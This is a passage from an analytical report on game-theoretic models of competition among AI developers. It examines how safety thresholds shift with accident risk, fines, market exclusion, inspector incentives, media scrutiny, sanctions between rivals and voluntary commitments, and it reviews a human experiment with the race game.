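| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | any risk | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | any risk | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | any risk | any risk | any risk |

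If inspections are rare, Conditionally Safe does much better than Always Safe because it loses customers to a careless rival for only one round. When p is above about 0.38, Always Safe does better because a developer that keeps testing wins the rival's customers whenever inspectors catch the rival. A developer that retaliates gives up much of this profit.

The figure of 0.25 at p = 0 seems too low. When p_r = 0.4, each developer in a population of Always Unsafe earns 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 per round. A Conditionally Safe newcomer behaves the same way from the second round on, yet the matrix gives it 2. This is because the matrix applies the accident risk to Always Unsafe but not to a Conditionally Safe developer that has started to cut corners. *To Regulate or Not* describes the risk as growing in proportion to the number of UNSAFE rounds, and in a long race against Always Unsafe, the newcomer would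 play UNSAFE in nearly every round.

If we apply the risk to both, the formula for Conditionally Safe becomes π_SS > (1 − p_r)π_UU, which is the condition for mutual SAFE to have a higher payoff than mutual UNSAFE. The last column of the table would then match the first column of thresholds. At p = 0, retaliation would lower the threshold for safe development from 0.64 to 0.50, not to 0.25.

Later work offers a possible justification for the exemption. Cimpeanu and colleagues make the risk depend on how often the winning team skipped its precautions, and Fernández Domingos and Han state that only a winner, or a team that ties for first place, can suffer a setback. This assumption may suit a short race if the danger lies in the finished system. In a race of a million rounds, developers earn their income from products they sell along the way, and it's hard to see why finishing half a step behind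 would protect a company from accidents with those products.

Conditionally Safe also requires a developer to know what its rival did in the last round, even when customers and inspectors rarely find out. The developer may be able to tell from the rival's speed, but if companies hide their progress until release, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, retaliation comes late. A delay of a few rounds does a developer little harm in a very long race, while retaliation fails in a short race even without a delay.

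Retaliation can also die out by chance, because Always Safe and Conditionally Safe developers behave identically and earn the same as long as nobody cuts corners. If retaliation dies out and p is low, Always Unsafe can spread again.

### Should anyone promote risk-taking?

In long races, developers may be more careful than is good for their own profits. When p = 0.5 and p_r = 0.2, each developer earns 1 per round if both play SAFE and 1.2 if both play UNSAFE, but imitation leads to SAFE. *To Regulate or Not* treats this as a dilemma zone too, with the roles of SAFE and UNSAFE reversed, so it recommends promoting UNSAFE development here.

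The researchers' later summaries are harder to interpret. *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, by Han, Santos and colleagues, states that with screening in a long race, winning companies take risks only when the risk is low. It adds that such risk-taking "should be regulated for society's benefit", which sounds like a call for restraint, but in the original, regulators should counteract compliance. It also says that incentives are harder to get right here than in a prisoner's dilemma, because the behaviour worth rewarding changes with the risk and the length of the race.

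In the example, each developer gains 0.2 per round if both cut corners. The welfare measure leaves out people outside the market. If cutting corners causes them an expected harm of more than 0.2 per developer per round, society as a whole loses and the recommendation is wrong.

We can also express this limit in terms of accidents. Suppose an accident does k times as much damage to outsiders as to the developer. Mutual UNSAFE then has a total value of 1.5(1 − p_r − kp_r) per developer, or 1.2 − 0.3k at p_r = 0.2. This falls below 1, and the advice to promote risk-taking fails, when k is above two thirds. This ratio may well be smaller for an untested film recommender, but it could be far larger for a medical or military system.

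The same objection applies to the innovation zone in short races. At p_r = 0.2 and W = 100, mutual UNSAFE pays 61.2 per round instead of 51, and the limit for k is again two thirds.

Revenue is also a poor measure of what customers gain, because the profits from undetected UNSAFE development come from people who would not have bought the product if they had known how it was developed. Fewer inspections raise these profits partly by keeping customers uninformed, and most people would not count that as an improvement in welfare.

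A regulator might still have good reason to allow faster work if customers benefit from getting products early. Whether a long race needs more or less caution depends on how this benefit compares with the harm to outsiders, neither of which is included in the payoff matrix.

### Earnings per round or earnings in total?

Even from the developers' own point of view, the innovation zone depends on how one measures their earnings. The matrix divides each developer's payoff by the number of rounds that developer took. Two careless developers share the same prize as two careful ones but finish in 67 rounds instead of 100, so each appears to earn 75 per round instead of 50.

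Each developer's total is the payoff per round times the number of rounds. Two careful developers earn 51 × 100 = 5,100 each. Two careless ones earn 76.5 × 66.7 ≈ 5,100 each if nothing goes wrong, and 5,100(1 − p_r) on average. At p_r = 0.2, mutual UNSAFE therefore yields more per round (61.2 versus 51) but less in total (about 4,080 versus 5,100).

The other totals are 10,080(1 − p_r) for Always Unsafe against Always Safe, and 120 for Always Safe against Always Unsafe. If we ignore sales again, the speed advantage cancels out of all three thresholds:

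| Short race, s = 1.5 | Mutual SAFE pays more above | Mutual SAFE is an equilibrium above | Imitation favours SAFE above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per round | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Total earnings | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The innovation zone disappears when payoffs are measured as totals instead of per round. Developers who split a fixed prize gain nothing by reaching it sooner, so any accident risk makes mutual UNSAFE worse for them than mutual SAFE. Every short race with a risk below two thirds is then in the dilemma zone. But safe development also spreads more easily. At p_r = 0.7, imitation favours UNSAFE if developers compare earnings per round and SAFE if they compare totals.

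Per-round earnings are the right measure if a developer that finishes one race can immediately start an identical one. Over 200 rounds, careful developers complete two races and earn 10,200 each, while careless ones complete three and earn 12,240 each at p_r = 0.2, even with the accidents. A firm that develops one app after another may be in this position. But the prize in the model is supremacy in a whole domain, which a company can hardly win every few years.

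The per-round figures are partly defensible if companies are impatient, because money that arrives 33 rounds earlier is worth more to a company that could invest it. For the boundary of the innovation zone to return to 0.33, the prize would have to lose about 1.2% of its value with each round of delay. That is a discount rate of 16% a year if a round is a month, which is high but not absurd for a risky technology company, and 88% a year if a round is a week.

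Fernández Domingos and Han compare expected totals in their experiment, where races last nine rounds on average whatever the players do. The prize of 100 goes to whoever has made more progress by the end. Each player then expects 59 under mutual SAFE and 68(1 − p_r) under mutual UNSAFE. For a choice between Always Safe and Always Unsafe, the three thresholds are 0.13, 0.51 and 0.66, close to those for total earnings. A small innovation zone remains because UNSAFE players save the cost of safety, not because they finish earlier.

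### Does the shortest race need the most regulation?

In a popular article, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) advise regulators to estimate how long each AI race will last, and conclude that the races due to end soonest will be the most important to regulate. This follows from the matrix if p_r is the same in short and long races. But p_r is the risk over the whole race, so it may be higher in a long race, where a careless developer sells products for longer and has more opportunities for an accident.

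Suppose instead that each UNSAFE round carries a 0.1% chance of a ruinous accident. When W = 100, a careless developer needs 67 rounds to finish, which gives a 6% chance of ruin over the whole race. That chance rises to 49% for W = 1,000 and 99.9% for W = 10,000. With p = 0.5 and payoffs measured as earnings per round, the shortest race is in the innovation zone, the middle one is in the dilemma zone, and in the longest one imitation favours SAFE. Only the middle race would therefore need a safety rule. If payoffs were measured as total earnings, the shortest race would need one as well.

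A fixed risk per round may exaggerate the danger of long races, because a company has presumably learned from earlier faults after a million rounds. It would also be odd for one accident to wipe out several decades of earnings. Still, to tell which zone a race was in, a regulator would need to know how the risk builds up over time as well as how long the race would last.

### More than two teams

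With more competitors, careful developers are more likely to face one that cuts corners. In a short race between N teams, careful teams get a share of the prize B only if all N teams are careful, in which case each gets B/N. If any teams cut corners, they split the whole prize equally.

The risk-dominance condition now adds up a strategy's payoffs over all possible numbers of careful and careless teams. For SAFE, only the all-careful group contributes. For UNSAFE, the prize shares add up to H_N = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. Per round, SAFE therefore has the advantage if B/(NW) > (1 − p_r)(sB/W)H_N, or

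p_r > 1 − 1/(N H_N s)

For two teams, N H_N = 2 × 1.5 = 3, which gives the earlier formula. For five teams, H_N is about 2.28, and with s = 1.5 the threshold is 0.94. The lower end of the dilemma zone stays at 0.33, because the teams split the prize in the same way whether all are careless or all are careful. So the zone in which *To Regulate or Not* recommends enforcing safety runs from 0.33 to 0.94 for five teams, compared with 0.33 to 0.78 for two.

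Five careful teams are in equilibrium when the accident risk is above 1 − 1/(Ns), or 0.87. Below that, a team that deserts the others gets the whole prize instead of a fifth of it, and the risk is too low to deter it. Agreements between a few companies are therefore fragile if another company can enter the race. Using totals, the upper end of the zone for five teams is still 0.91, so this result depends much less on the accounting method than the innovation zone does.

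### Networks and highly connected developers

So far, every developer has been equally likely to race against every other. When Cimpeanu and colleagues gave a few developers very many competitors, unsafe development became less common. This seems to be because a developer's payoff in their model is the sum of its payoffs from all its races. A developer with 100 competitors therefore usually earns far more than one with two, and its neighbours tend to copy it.

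In a short race with p_r = 0.5, a highly connected developer, or hub, that plays UNSAFE earns about 76 from each careful neighbour, but only 38 from each once they have copied it. A hub that plays SAFE and is copied earns 51 from each neighbour. Being copied therefore helps careful hubs but hurts careless ones. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of competitors, the results became similar to those for populations without hubs, which supports this explanation.

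The researchers also placed developers that always play SAFE, whatever they earn, in the best-connected positions. In short races in the dilemma zone, a few of these developers made many others careful, especially in tightly clustered networks. In long races, one such developer (0.1% of the population) in the largest hub was usually enough to make everyone careful. This can do harm by the researchers' own measure, because it also happened where developers would have earned more from mutual UNSAFE.

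Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators could concentrate on a few influential developers. This would be much cheaper than inspecting everyone, but it relies on a market with many separate prizes. Each link in their network is its own race for a prize of 10,000, so a hub with 100 competitors can win 100 prizes. A large company that sells AI products in many different markets may resemble such a hub. If all developers are competing for the same prize, even a well-connected careful company loses to a careless one.

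## What being caught costs: fines, exclusion, rewards and inspectors

In the original model, a developer that inspectors catch loses only one round's revenue. Detection therefore has to be frequent to deter corner-cutting in a single round, and it has little effect in a short race for a large prize. A regulator that can't catch more offenders can still increase the penalty for those it does catch.

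### Fines

Let an offender pay a fine F on top of the revenue it loses. Against a careful rival, UNSAFE brings 2.4 with probability 1 − p and costs F with probability p, while SAFE still brings 1. SAFE is the better choice if 1 > 2.4(1 − p) − pF, which gives

p > 1.4/(2.4 + F)

The fine, F, adds to the 2.4 in revenue that a caught developer loses. The threshold is then [c + b(s − 1)/(2(s + 1))] / [sb/(s + 1) + F]. If the rival is careless, SAFE is the better choice when 2p² + (2.4 + F)p > 1.4.

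| Fine F | SAFE is the best reply to UNSAFE above | SAFE is the best reply to SAFE above | Mutual SAFE pays more than mutual UNSAFE above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 11.6 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.085 |

A fine of 4.6, slightly more than the whole market is worth in a round, lowers the necessary detection probability from 58% to 20%. A fine of 11.6 lowers it to 10%. Fines also nearly eliminate the chicken range, because an offender pays the same fine whatever its rival does. Above F = 4.6, the developers prefer mutual SAFE even when inspections are too infrequent to make it an equilibrium, because both would pay fines under mutual UNSAFE. The fines go to the state, so they are a loss to the developers but not to society.

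In *Crime and punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) treated the size of a punishment and the spending that makes a conviction more likely as separate public decisions. For a developer that cares only about its average loss, a higher fine can make up for a lower chance of being caught. A 20% chance of losing 7 and a 10% chance of losing 14 both give an average loss of 1.4. Inspectors need salaries, while raising a fine only requires changing the law, so the cheapest way to deter such a developer seems to be a huge fine and very few inspections. A company that likes to gamble, however, will respond more to a higher chance of being caught than to a higher fine.

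*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same rule to data protection. An organisation complies if compliance costs less than the detection probability times the sum of the fine and a further loss. The paper says that raising the detection probability has more effect than raising the fine. In the running example with F = 4.6, making detection 10% more likely raises the expected loss by 10%, while a 10% higher fine raises it by 6.6%. This comparison does not show which increase would cost less to achieve.

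In the book's audit example, an auditor who examines 8 of 20 controls, and spots a fault in an examined control with probability 0.8, has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one annual audit and a 69% chance over three. If a round lasts a year, a fine of about 2 is enough to deter a developer in the running example at a 32% chance of detection. If automated checks found every fault in those 8 controls, the chance would rise to 40%, and a fine of 1.1 would be enough.

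### What limits the size of a fine

Bankruptcy limits fines just as it limits damages for accidents. If the developer's assets are worth 4.6, no fine can lower the threshold below 20%. If it has no assets, the threshold stays at 58%. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of frontier AI, calls companies with too few assets to pay judgment-proof and cites strong evidence of the problem in environmental liability. Insurance can help, because the insurer can pay and so has a reason to check its customers' precautions, but it has to be compulsory, since a company has no reason to insure against claims it could never pay. Insurance suits damages for accidents better than fines, which companies often cannot insure against.

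Inspectors also make mistakes, a complication that Polinsky and Shavell (2008) include in their survey of the economics of enforcement, *law, public enforcement of*. If inspectors wrongly accuse careful developers in 10% of rounds and the fine is 11.6, a careful developer with a careful rival loses an average of 0.18 per round instead of earning 1, and might well leave the market. These false accusations also raise the detection probability needed for deterrence from 10% to 19%. A fine of any size deters carelessness only if inspectors catch careless developers more often than they accuse careful ones.

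Very large fines for small offences also weaken what economists call marginal deterrence. If skipping one minor test carries the same fine as skipping all of them, a developer that has skipped one may as well skip the rest.

### Longer exclusion

A regulator can also keep an offender out of the market for longer, which works even if the offender has no assets. Let each exclusion last u rounds, including the one in which inspectors catch the developer. Between exclusions, a developer that always cuts corners has (1 − p)/p rounds of sales on average. Against a careful rival, it therefore earns 2.4 in a fraction (1 − p)/(1 + (u − 1)p) of all rounds. In a race so long that the prize doesn't matter, it would do better to test if

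p > 1.4/(u + 1.4)

This is 0.58 for one round, 0.22 for five rounds and 0.12 for ten. Each additional round of exclusion has the same effect as a fine of 1, because the developer could have earned 1 in that round by testing.

A fine of 4 and an exclusion of five rounds both make SAFE the best reply to SAFE above p = 0.22. SAFE becomes the best reply to UNSAFE above p = 0.21 with the fine, but above p = 0.13 with the exclusion, because a careful developer has the market to itself for five rounds each time its rival is shut out. Exclusion therefore gets one developer to test at a lower p than the fine does, and leaves a wider range of p in which only one tests.

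The appendix to *To Regulate or Not* adds longer exclusion from sales to the full model. If the exclusion covers a substantial part of a very long race, the outcome is the same as if detection were certain, however small p is. A developer that cuts corners for thousands of rounds is almost sure to get caught early, and from then on it sells nothing. In short races, exclusion still changes nothing.

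### Losing the race

The result changes if a single detection makes a developer lose the race. In a short race with W = 100, s = 1.5, no accidents and a prize so large that we can ignore sales, an Always Unsafe developer needs about 67 rounds to finish. It avoids detection throughout with probability (1 − p)^67, where p is the detection probability per round. If it does, and its rival is careful, it wins a prize worth sB/W per round, three times the B/(2W) it would get if both were careful. SAFE is therefore the best reply to SAFE if (1 − p)^67 is below one third, which happens when p is above only about 1.6%.

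If developers compare total earnings instead of earnings per round, 1.0% is enough. SAFE becomes the best reply to UNSAFE at about 1.1% per round, because the careful developer gets the whole prize when its rival drops out.

The 1.6% figure applies only to a developer that must either always cut corners or never do so. A developer that cuts corners in just two rounds gains a full step, finishes narrowly ahead of a careful rival and takes the whole prize. At a detection rate of 1.6% per round, its chance of getting caught is about 3%. To deter it, inspectors would have to detect about 30% of violations in each round.

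An audit of the whole development record before anyone receives the prize would work better. If it exposed both kinds of offender at least two thirds of the time, neither would gain by cheating. Vaccine development comes close to this arrangement. Han and colleagues point out in their study of voluntary commitments that a vaccine developer must show that it followed safety procedures before it can profit, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually release its product without doing so.

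A final audit works only if the winner can't use its lead before the audit ends. In Gan's game between two governments, a finding of cheating has no effect once the cheating country has achieved breakout. Gan adds that if governments discount the future, a late finding would matter less to the cheater, so deterrence would require more monitoring than the basic threshold.

### An inspector who can choose not to look

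All these thresholds take the detection probability as given, but inspectors have budgets and interests of their own. Suppose the inspector pays 0.5 for an inspection, which always reveals an offence, and gains 5 from catching an offender. The developer has a careful rival, and the fine is 4.6. The developer's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
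| **Developer plays SAFE** | 1, −0.5 | 1, 0 |
| **Developer plays UNSAFE** | −4.6, 4.5 | 2.4, 0 |

No cell is an equilibrium. If the developer tests, the inspector saves money by staying away, but then the developer does better to skip the tests. That makes an inspection worthwhile, which in turn makes testing worthwhile. The only equilibrium is mixed. Let x be the share of rounds with an inspection and y the share in which the developer plays UNSAFE:

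- The developer is indifferent if 2.4(1 − x) − 4.6x = 1, so x = 0.20.
- The inspector is indifferent if 5y = 0.5, so y = 0.10.

If we raise the fine to 11.6, x falls to 0.10 and y stays at 0.10. The higher fine halves inspections without reducing violations. If violations became rarer, inspecting would no longer be worthwhile, and the inspector would stop until violations became more common. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the same logic to an AI system and its auditor, calls this result the "paradox of penalties".

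The paradox disappears if the inspector can commit to an inspection rate in advance. With F = 4.6, a binding promise to inspect 21% of rounds makes the developer test every time. Violations fall from 10% to zero, and inspections cost 0.105 per round, slightly more than the 0.10 in the mixed equilibrium. With commitment, a higher fine reduces inspection spending while violations stay at zero. But the inspector never catches anyone, so a government looking for savings may well decide that it doesn't need one.

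Fines also reduce violations if the inspector keeps the money. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of whether AI companies remove people's data from their trained systems, with an auditor that weighs fine revenue against the cost of inspections. If a catch is worth the fine F to the inspector in our example, the violation rate y is 0.5/F, so raising the fine from 4.6 to 11.6 lowers violations from 11% to 4%. If the inspector has staff for only 15% of rounds, a fine of 11.6 still deters violations but a fine of 4.6 does not.

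People don't follow the mixed equilibrium exactly. According to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, laboratory experiments confirm that higher punishments lead to fewer inspections, but also show that offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts. A government that raises fines can therefore expect fewer violations, though perhaps a smaller drop than it hoped for if its inspectors inspect less often.

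### Paying private regulators

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds inspectors to the AI race, based on a proposal in which governments license private regulators and every AI company has to hire one. A regulator can be thorough, which costs it 1 and lets it detect an unsafe company with probability 0.6, or lax, which costs nothing and detects nothing. Regulators choose first, and companies see their choice. A company may be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a thorough regulator. A company caught being unsafe has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one. It then has a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival, so detection matters even in a short race.

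The government can pay regulators in two ways. A bounty rewards them only for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator has missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn:

| Companies are | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
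| always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| safe only under a thorough regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because a thorough regulator deters companies from being unsafe and then has nobody to catch. The vigilant payment makes thoroughness worthwhile in the last row, where thoroughness influences what companies do. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough, which is 1. It does not prevent complacency. Once companies are safe out of habit, a lax regulator earns more than a thorough one, so regulators become lax and unsafe companies can return.

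By the researchers' measure, the payment can be too large. Above about 2.8, it would make regulators thorough even where companies always cut corners, including in races with so little risk that the companies would earn more without supervision. For the same reason, Bova and colleagues find that a detection rate of about 0.6 works best and that a higher rate leads to over-regulation. As in the original model, this judgement would change if products harmed outsiders. The scheme also needs a government that can discover what its private regulators missed, and if it could do this reliably, it might not need them.

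### Journalists and users as inspectors

Bad publicity can also discipline a developer. In May 2024, Google's AI search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, and the company adjusted the feature after the story spread. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this case and asks whether media could keep developers careful without a government. In its model, users can adopt every product, adopt none, follow a free outlet that guesses at random, or pay for one that usually identifies unsafe products. Developers earn 0.4 when a user adopts their product. Users gain 0.4 from a safe product and lose 0.8 from an unsafe one.

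If all users follow an outlet that is right 90% of the time, a developer sells to 90% of them with a safe product and to 10% with an unsafe one. Safety is therefore worthwhile for the developer only if it costs less than 0.32. In the simulations the limit was lower, at about 0.25, because some users don't pay for information. When every product is safe, a user who trusts every developer gains 0.40, while one who pays 0.1 for good reporting gains only 0.26. Users then stop paying, unsafe products return, and reporting becomes valuable again.

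These users behave much like the inspector who stops looking when violations are rare. The cycle can also break down. The model ended with only unsafe products and no users from 38.6% of roughly 1.2 million starting points. Developers and users did escape this state in simulations with small populations and occasional random changes of strategy.

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, include regulators as well. If journalists always report accurately on developers, unsafe products find no users, so developers test without any regulator. Journalists can also report on the regulators, and users then adopt AI only if the regulator does its job. This gives the regulator a motive to enforce the rules, since it earns money from adoption, for example through taxes on sales. Safe development with full enforcement is stable if three conditions hold:

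- The regulator earns more from adoption than enforcement costs.
- The penalty for unsafe work is higher than the cost of safety.
- Journalists have enough reputation at stake to pay for an investigation.

The last condition can be hard to meet. In the researchers' numerical example, a journalist who doesn't investigate is wrong half the time and loses 1 when wrong. An investigation that costs 0.5 is then always worthwhile, but one that costs 5 is worthwhile only if a correct report brings a benefit of more than 9. Most AI safety failures take much more effort to uncover than an AI system's advice to put glue on pizza.

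### Slowing down offenders and helping careful rivals

Developers might also punish or reward each other. In their study of incentives, Han and colleagues add a "punisher", which always plays SAFE and slows down a rival that played UNSAFE in the previous round. It could do this by reporting the rival or refusing to work with it. The rival's speed falls by s_β and the punisher's own speed by s_α. A "rewarder" also plays SAFE and speeds up a careful rival by s_β, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff, but slows itself by s_α. The simulations use the short race from the running example, with W = 100 and a prize of 10,000.

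Punishment can work even if it hurts both sides equally. At s = 1.5, imitation favours Always Safe over Always Unsafe when the setback probability p_r is above 0.78. For punishers, the threshold falls to 0.72 if both sides lose 0.5 in speed, 0.60 if both lose 1, and 0.33 if both lose 1.5. In the last case neither developer ever finishes, so the punisher gives up its own chance of the prize to deny it to the offender. The dilemma zone starts at p_r = 0.33, so punishment this strong favours careful work throughout the zone.

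The two smaller effects depend on measuring earnings per round. An offender that keeps moving still collects the whole prize, only later. If developers compare total earnings, an equal slowdown makes almost no difference until it stops both of them.

A punishment that slows the punisher by 0.3 and the offender by 1 is far stronger. Their speeds become 0.7 and 0.5, so the careful developer wins. Careful developers then spread even in the innovation zone. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation and consider it the main drawback of punishment, though their measure of welfare ignores outsiders.

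Rewards avoid this problem but are harder to sustain. Imitation favours rewarders over Always Unsafe if

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s)

so a reward helps only if the receiver gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 and the receiver gains 3, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. However, Always Safe developers accept the help without returning it, so they soon replace the rewarders, and careless developers can then replace them. Rewarders are therefore rare at any time, although their presence makes careful work more common.

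In the dilemma zone, punishment reduced unsafe development at least as much as rewards did, except when a reward greatly lowered the giver's payoff and raised the receiver's by much more. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the risk of a technology is unknown, and that sanctions may be better once the risk is clearly high. In both schemes, developers always learn what their rival did in the previous round. Real companies would often have to guess, and they would have a motive to accuse competitors falsely if an accusation could slow them down.

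### Voluntary commitments

Han and colleagues also propose punishing only developers that break a promise. Before a race, two developers can agree to play SAFE, but the agreement holds only if both sign. If one refuses, a developer that was willing to sign plays UNSAFE, and nobody is punished. Some developers never sign, and they may be careful or careless. Others sign and cheat. Among the honest signers, some slow down a cheating partner even though this lowers their own payoff, while others leave that to someone else.

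In the same short race, two honest signers earn the payoff for mutual SAFE. A signer that meets a careless non-signer cuts corners too, so both earn the payoff for mutual UNSAFE, the same as two careless non-signers. Signing therefore gives a higher payoff once p_r is above 0.33, where mutual SAFE starts to earn more than mutual UNSAFE. A refusal to sign also warns signers that the other developer may cut corners, a warning that Conditionally Safe developers get one round too late.

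The simulation results match this reasoning. Careless non-signers dominate at low risk, honest signers that punish cheats dominate at intermediate risk, and at high risk most developers are careful without signing anything. Punishing every UNSAFE developer instead suppresses risk-taking in the innovation zone if punishment is effective and takes little from the punisher's payoff. Otherwise, it leaves much of the dilemma zone unsafe.

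Sanctions are still necessary, because an unpunished cheat would win the whole prize from an honest partner. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. An outside institution can punish cheats instead. The results were similar when it reduced a cheat's speed by 1, but weaker when the reduction was 0.5, which leaves the cheat as fast as its careful partner.

A developer that never signs escapes every sanction, even if its products harm other people. Each commitment is also between only two developers, and Han and colleagues leave larger groups to future work. If an agreement among five companies held only when all five signed, one refusal would release the other four.

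## How people and language models play the game

The payoff matrix shows what developers would do if they calculated their best replies or copied whoever earned more, but real people may do neither. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore paid people to play the race online in pairs, each acting as a company seeking technological supremacy.

### The rules of the experiment

In each round, both players chose SAFE or UNSAFE at the same time. SAFE moved a player forward by one step and UNSAFE by one and a half. As in the running example, each player earned 1 if both played SAFE and 2 if both played UNSAFE. If they chose differently, the UNSAFE player earned 2.4 and the SAFE player 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone further then received a prize of 100 points,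 or 50 each if they tied. A hundred points were worth £2, on top of a fixed payment of £2.

A player's risk of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen UNSAFE. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90%, a player who chose UNSAFE in three of nine rounds faced a 30% risk. Only a player who won or tied for first place could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Before each choice, players could see the previous moves and the current earnings, risk and progress.

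### What the theory predicts

For players who always make the same choice, the expected totals over nine rounds are:

- Always Safe against itself: 50 + 9 × 1 = 59
- Always Safe against Always Unsafe: 9 × 0.6 = 5.4
- Always Unsafe against Always Safe: (1 − p_r)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p_r)
- Always Unsafe against itself: (1 − p_r)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − p_r)

Mutual SAFE therefore has a higher payoff than mutual UNSAFE when the maximum risk p_r is above 0.13. Mutual SAFE is an equilibrium when p_r is above 0.515, where 59 exceeds 121.6(1 − p_r). Mutual UNSAFE is an equilibrium up to 0.921, where 68(1 − p_r) falls to 5.4. Both players should cut corners when the maximum risk is 10%, but they are in a coordination game when it is 60% or 90%.

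This changes if players can respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han add Conditionally Safe and a strategy that opens with UNSAFE and then copies the rival's last move, which they call Conditionally Antisocial Safe and this report calls Conditionally Unsafe. Against Always Safe, Conditionally Unsafe plays UNSAFE once and SAFE from then on, so it finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, it earns 100 + 2.4 + 8 = 110.4, with a 10% chance of losing it all. That averages about 99, compared with 59 for playing SAFE throughout. Always Safe is therefore not an equilibrium strategy at any of the three risk levels.

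Conditionally Safe does better because it retaliates. If it meets Conditionally Unsafe, the two take turns playing UNSAFE, so the player who opened with UNSAFE leads after odd rounds and ties after even ones. With a maximum risk of 90%, that player can expect to earn about 57 in a nine-round race and 34 in an eight-round race. The player would have earned 59 and 58 by staying SAFE against a Conditionally Safe rival.

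Against Always Unsafe, Conditionally Safe loses by half a step but keeps its 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 points, because the loser cannot suffer a setback. If it played UNSAFE from the start, it would tie and could expect only 6.8 points. When the risk is this high, losing narrowly is better than winning, but only because of the rule that spares the loser.

The next table compares these predictions with what people did. The second-to-last column comes from a model in which successful strategies spread by imitation, which Pham and colleagues reconstructed using the researchers' reference setting.

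| Maximum risk | Total if both always play SAFE | Total if both always play UNSAFE | Equilibrium strategies | UNSAFE choices predicted by the imitation model | UNSAFE choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | Always Unsafe, Conditionally Unsafe | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | Always Unsafe, Conditionally Unsafe | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | Conditionally Safe | 2% | 56% |

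### What people did

The main analysis covers 338 people and their choices from the second round on. The data supported neither of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered before collecting it. They had expected people to play SAFE more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they had expected people's attitude to risk to influence their choices.

The share of UNSAFE choices was 56% at both risk levels. The study was not designed to detect a very small difference, so one may exist, but the data rule out anything like the predicted fall from 98% to 2%.

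The researchers measured attitudes to risk by having each person pick one of six gambles before the race. The gambles ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to play UNSAFE.

The group with a maximum risk of 10% did choose UNSAFE more often, in 64% of cases. However, the researchers added this group after seeing that people's behaviour differed from their predictions, and they ran it later than the others. More of its members were also from South Africa (69%, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group). Once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant.

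People earned much less by ignoring the risk when it was high. Suppose two players each choose UNSAFE in 56% of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90%. Each earns about 14 from the rounds, and the winner also gets 100 but has a 50% chance of losing everything. The average is (0.5 × 114 + 14)/2, or about 35, compared with 59 if both had always played SAFE. At a maximum risk of 10%, with 64% UNSAFE choices, the average is about 61, so cutting corners did not lower those players' earnings.

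A rate of 56% is also close to the 50% expected from random choice. The imitation model fits the data best when payoffs have very little influence on which strategies people copy. Some players may not have understood the game well, although everyone had to pass a comprehension test. But players' choices were not entirely random, because they varied with what the rival had just done.

### The rival's last move and falling behind

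After the registered tests found nothing, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory findings are weaker evidence because searching through many possible patterns can turn up some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that people were more likely to play UNSAFE if their rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, if a player's own last move was SAFE, an UNSAFE move by the rival multiplied the player's odds of playing UNSAFE by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). That would raise a 50% chance of playing UNSAFE to about 65%.

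The effect is weaker in the type of regression that the researchers registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more inclined to play UNSAFE than others. The coefficient is then 0.282 (p = 0.057), enough to raise a probability from 50% to 57%. Part of the larger estimate may therefore reflect pairs in which both players often chose UNSAFE, rather than one player reacting to the other.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is less solid. When both players had just played SAFE, each step of lead lowered the odds of UNSAFE, with a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048). A player one step behind would choose UNSAFE about 57% of the time instead of 50%. Without a control for the player's opening move, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113).

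The effect of a lead also depends on the player's own last move. If a player had just chosen UNSAFE and the rival SAFE, a lead made another UNSAFE choice slightly more likely (the coefficients add up to −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.17). When the regression estimates a single effect of position for all situations, it is also positive, at 0.106, but not significant at the 5% level.

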